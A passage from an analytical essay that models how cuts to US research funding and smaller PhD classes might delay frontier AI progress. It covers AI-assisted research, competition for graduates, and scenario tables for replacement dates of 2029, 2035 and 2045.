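The effect of the cuts depends partly on whether AI makes researchers faster or does research on its own. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and would lose 30 of them to the cuts. If AI makes each person twice as productive, the lab still loses 3% of its research labour. If AI does the work of another 1,000 researchers on its own, the lab loses 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%. Once AI does the work of 99,000, the loss is 0.03%.

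AI still seems closer to making researchers faster than to replacing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon.

AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's best model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025.

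Researchers could become more valuable before AI replaces them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. When AI speeds up the other tasks, the ones that need people delay more of the work. As AI improves, fewer tasks need people. A shortage of researchers might therefore hurt the labs most in the last few years before full automation. The AI Futures Project's forecast puts those years at 2026 and 2027, when the labs can still recruit from the large PhD classes that started before the cuts.

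### What the model leaves out

Labs also lose research that universities would have published, which could affect AI well before the shortage of graduates does.

NSF provides roughly a quarter of federal support for AI research at US universities, so a 17% cut to its AI grants, the upper estimate for CISE's cut, would reduce that support by about 4%. If every 1% drop in public research slowed frontier AI progress by 0.1%, progress would be 0.4% slower, about a quarter of the effect of the missing graduates in the main case. If every 1% drop slowed it by 0.5%, progress would be 2% slower, and the lost research would matter more than the missing graduates. Nobody has measured this effect of public research on AI progress, and research in other countries would soften the loss.

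The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. If a few people produce most of the important ideas, a smaller PhD class will usually make no visible difference to a lab, but it could occasionally delay an idea as important as the transformer by several years. Departments may still spot and admit some of these people. Others might go abroad, or join a lab without a PhD as Chris Olah did.

Competition for staff would delay the effect on frontier labs, because they can outbid most employers. Suppose 1,000 people finish computing PhDs, with 620 going to companies and 380 going elsewhere, mostly to universities. If only 850 graduate and companies still hire 620, 230 remain for everyone else, about 40% fewer. The shortage would then barely affect hiring at frontier labs but would leave universities with far fewer new professors. Universities would therefore train fewer students in the 2030s,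 which could reduce the labs' supply of researchers in the 2040s.

### Three possible dates

The table applies the staffing model to three dates at which AI might be able to replace the best human researchers. It assumes that the full shortage begins in 2031 and lasts until the replacement date, that a is 0.5, and that AI replaces no researchers before that date. The assumptions about when the full shortage begins and how long it lasts probably make the delays too long for the main case, because staff turn over gradually and Congress or a later administration could reverse the cuts.

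| Date without the cuts | Delay with 15% fewer graduates, 20% of hires | Delay with 40% fewer graduates, 50% of hires |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | None | None |
| 2035 | 3 weeks | Nearly 6 months |
| 2045 | 2.6 months | 20 months |

If transformative AI arrives before 2030, most of the students whom the cuts kept out of PhD programs in 2025 and 2026 would still have been working on their degrees. Frontier labs may even gain recruits if students and academics who lose their grants leave universities for companies.

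The cuts could still affect what people outside the labs know about AI during those years. METR needed the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff for an assessment that changed several forecasts, so losing even a few independent researchers could matter. The cuts don't threaten METR's funding, which comes from donations, but university researchers who test companies' models are more exposed because many of them rely on grants.

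If AI arrives in the 2030s, labs will have begun to have fewer graduates to hire, but in the main case the delay is too short to notice given the uncertainty in any forecast. The cuts would delay AI by half a year only if they became much deeper and lasted for several more admissions rounds, labs found no replacements for the missing graduates, and AI took over little research work before then. The last condition seems unlikely given how much research work AI already does at Anthropic.

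If the date is in the 2040s or later, the case for worrying about frontier AI is much stronger. By then, some of the students who didn't start in 2025 would have become professors with students of their own. Basic research that NSF didn't fund would also have had time to become useful, as reinforcement learning did. The table leaves out both effects, so the delay could be longer than it shows. But the US would also have much more time to rebuild, including more than a dozen further federal budgets.

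Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If labs or governments acted on this, people who start a PhD now might graduate while there was still research for them to do, including on safety. Tadepalli's analysis favours rules that limit research compute. Under such rules, a lab short of researchers could no longer compensate by buying more chips.
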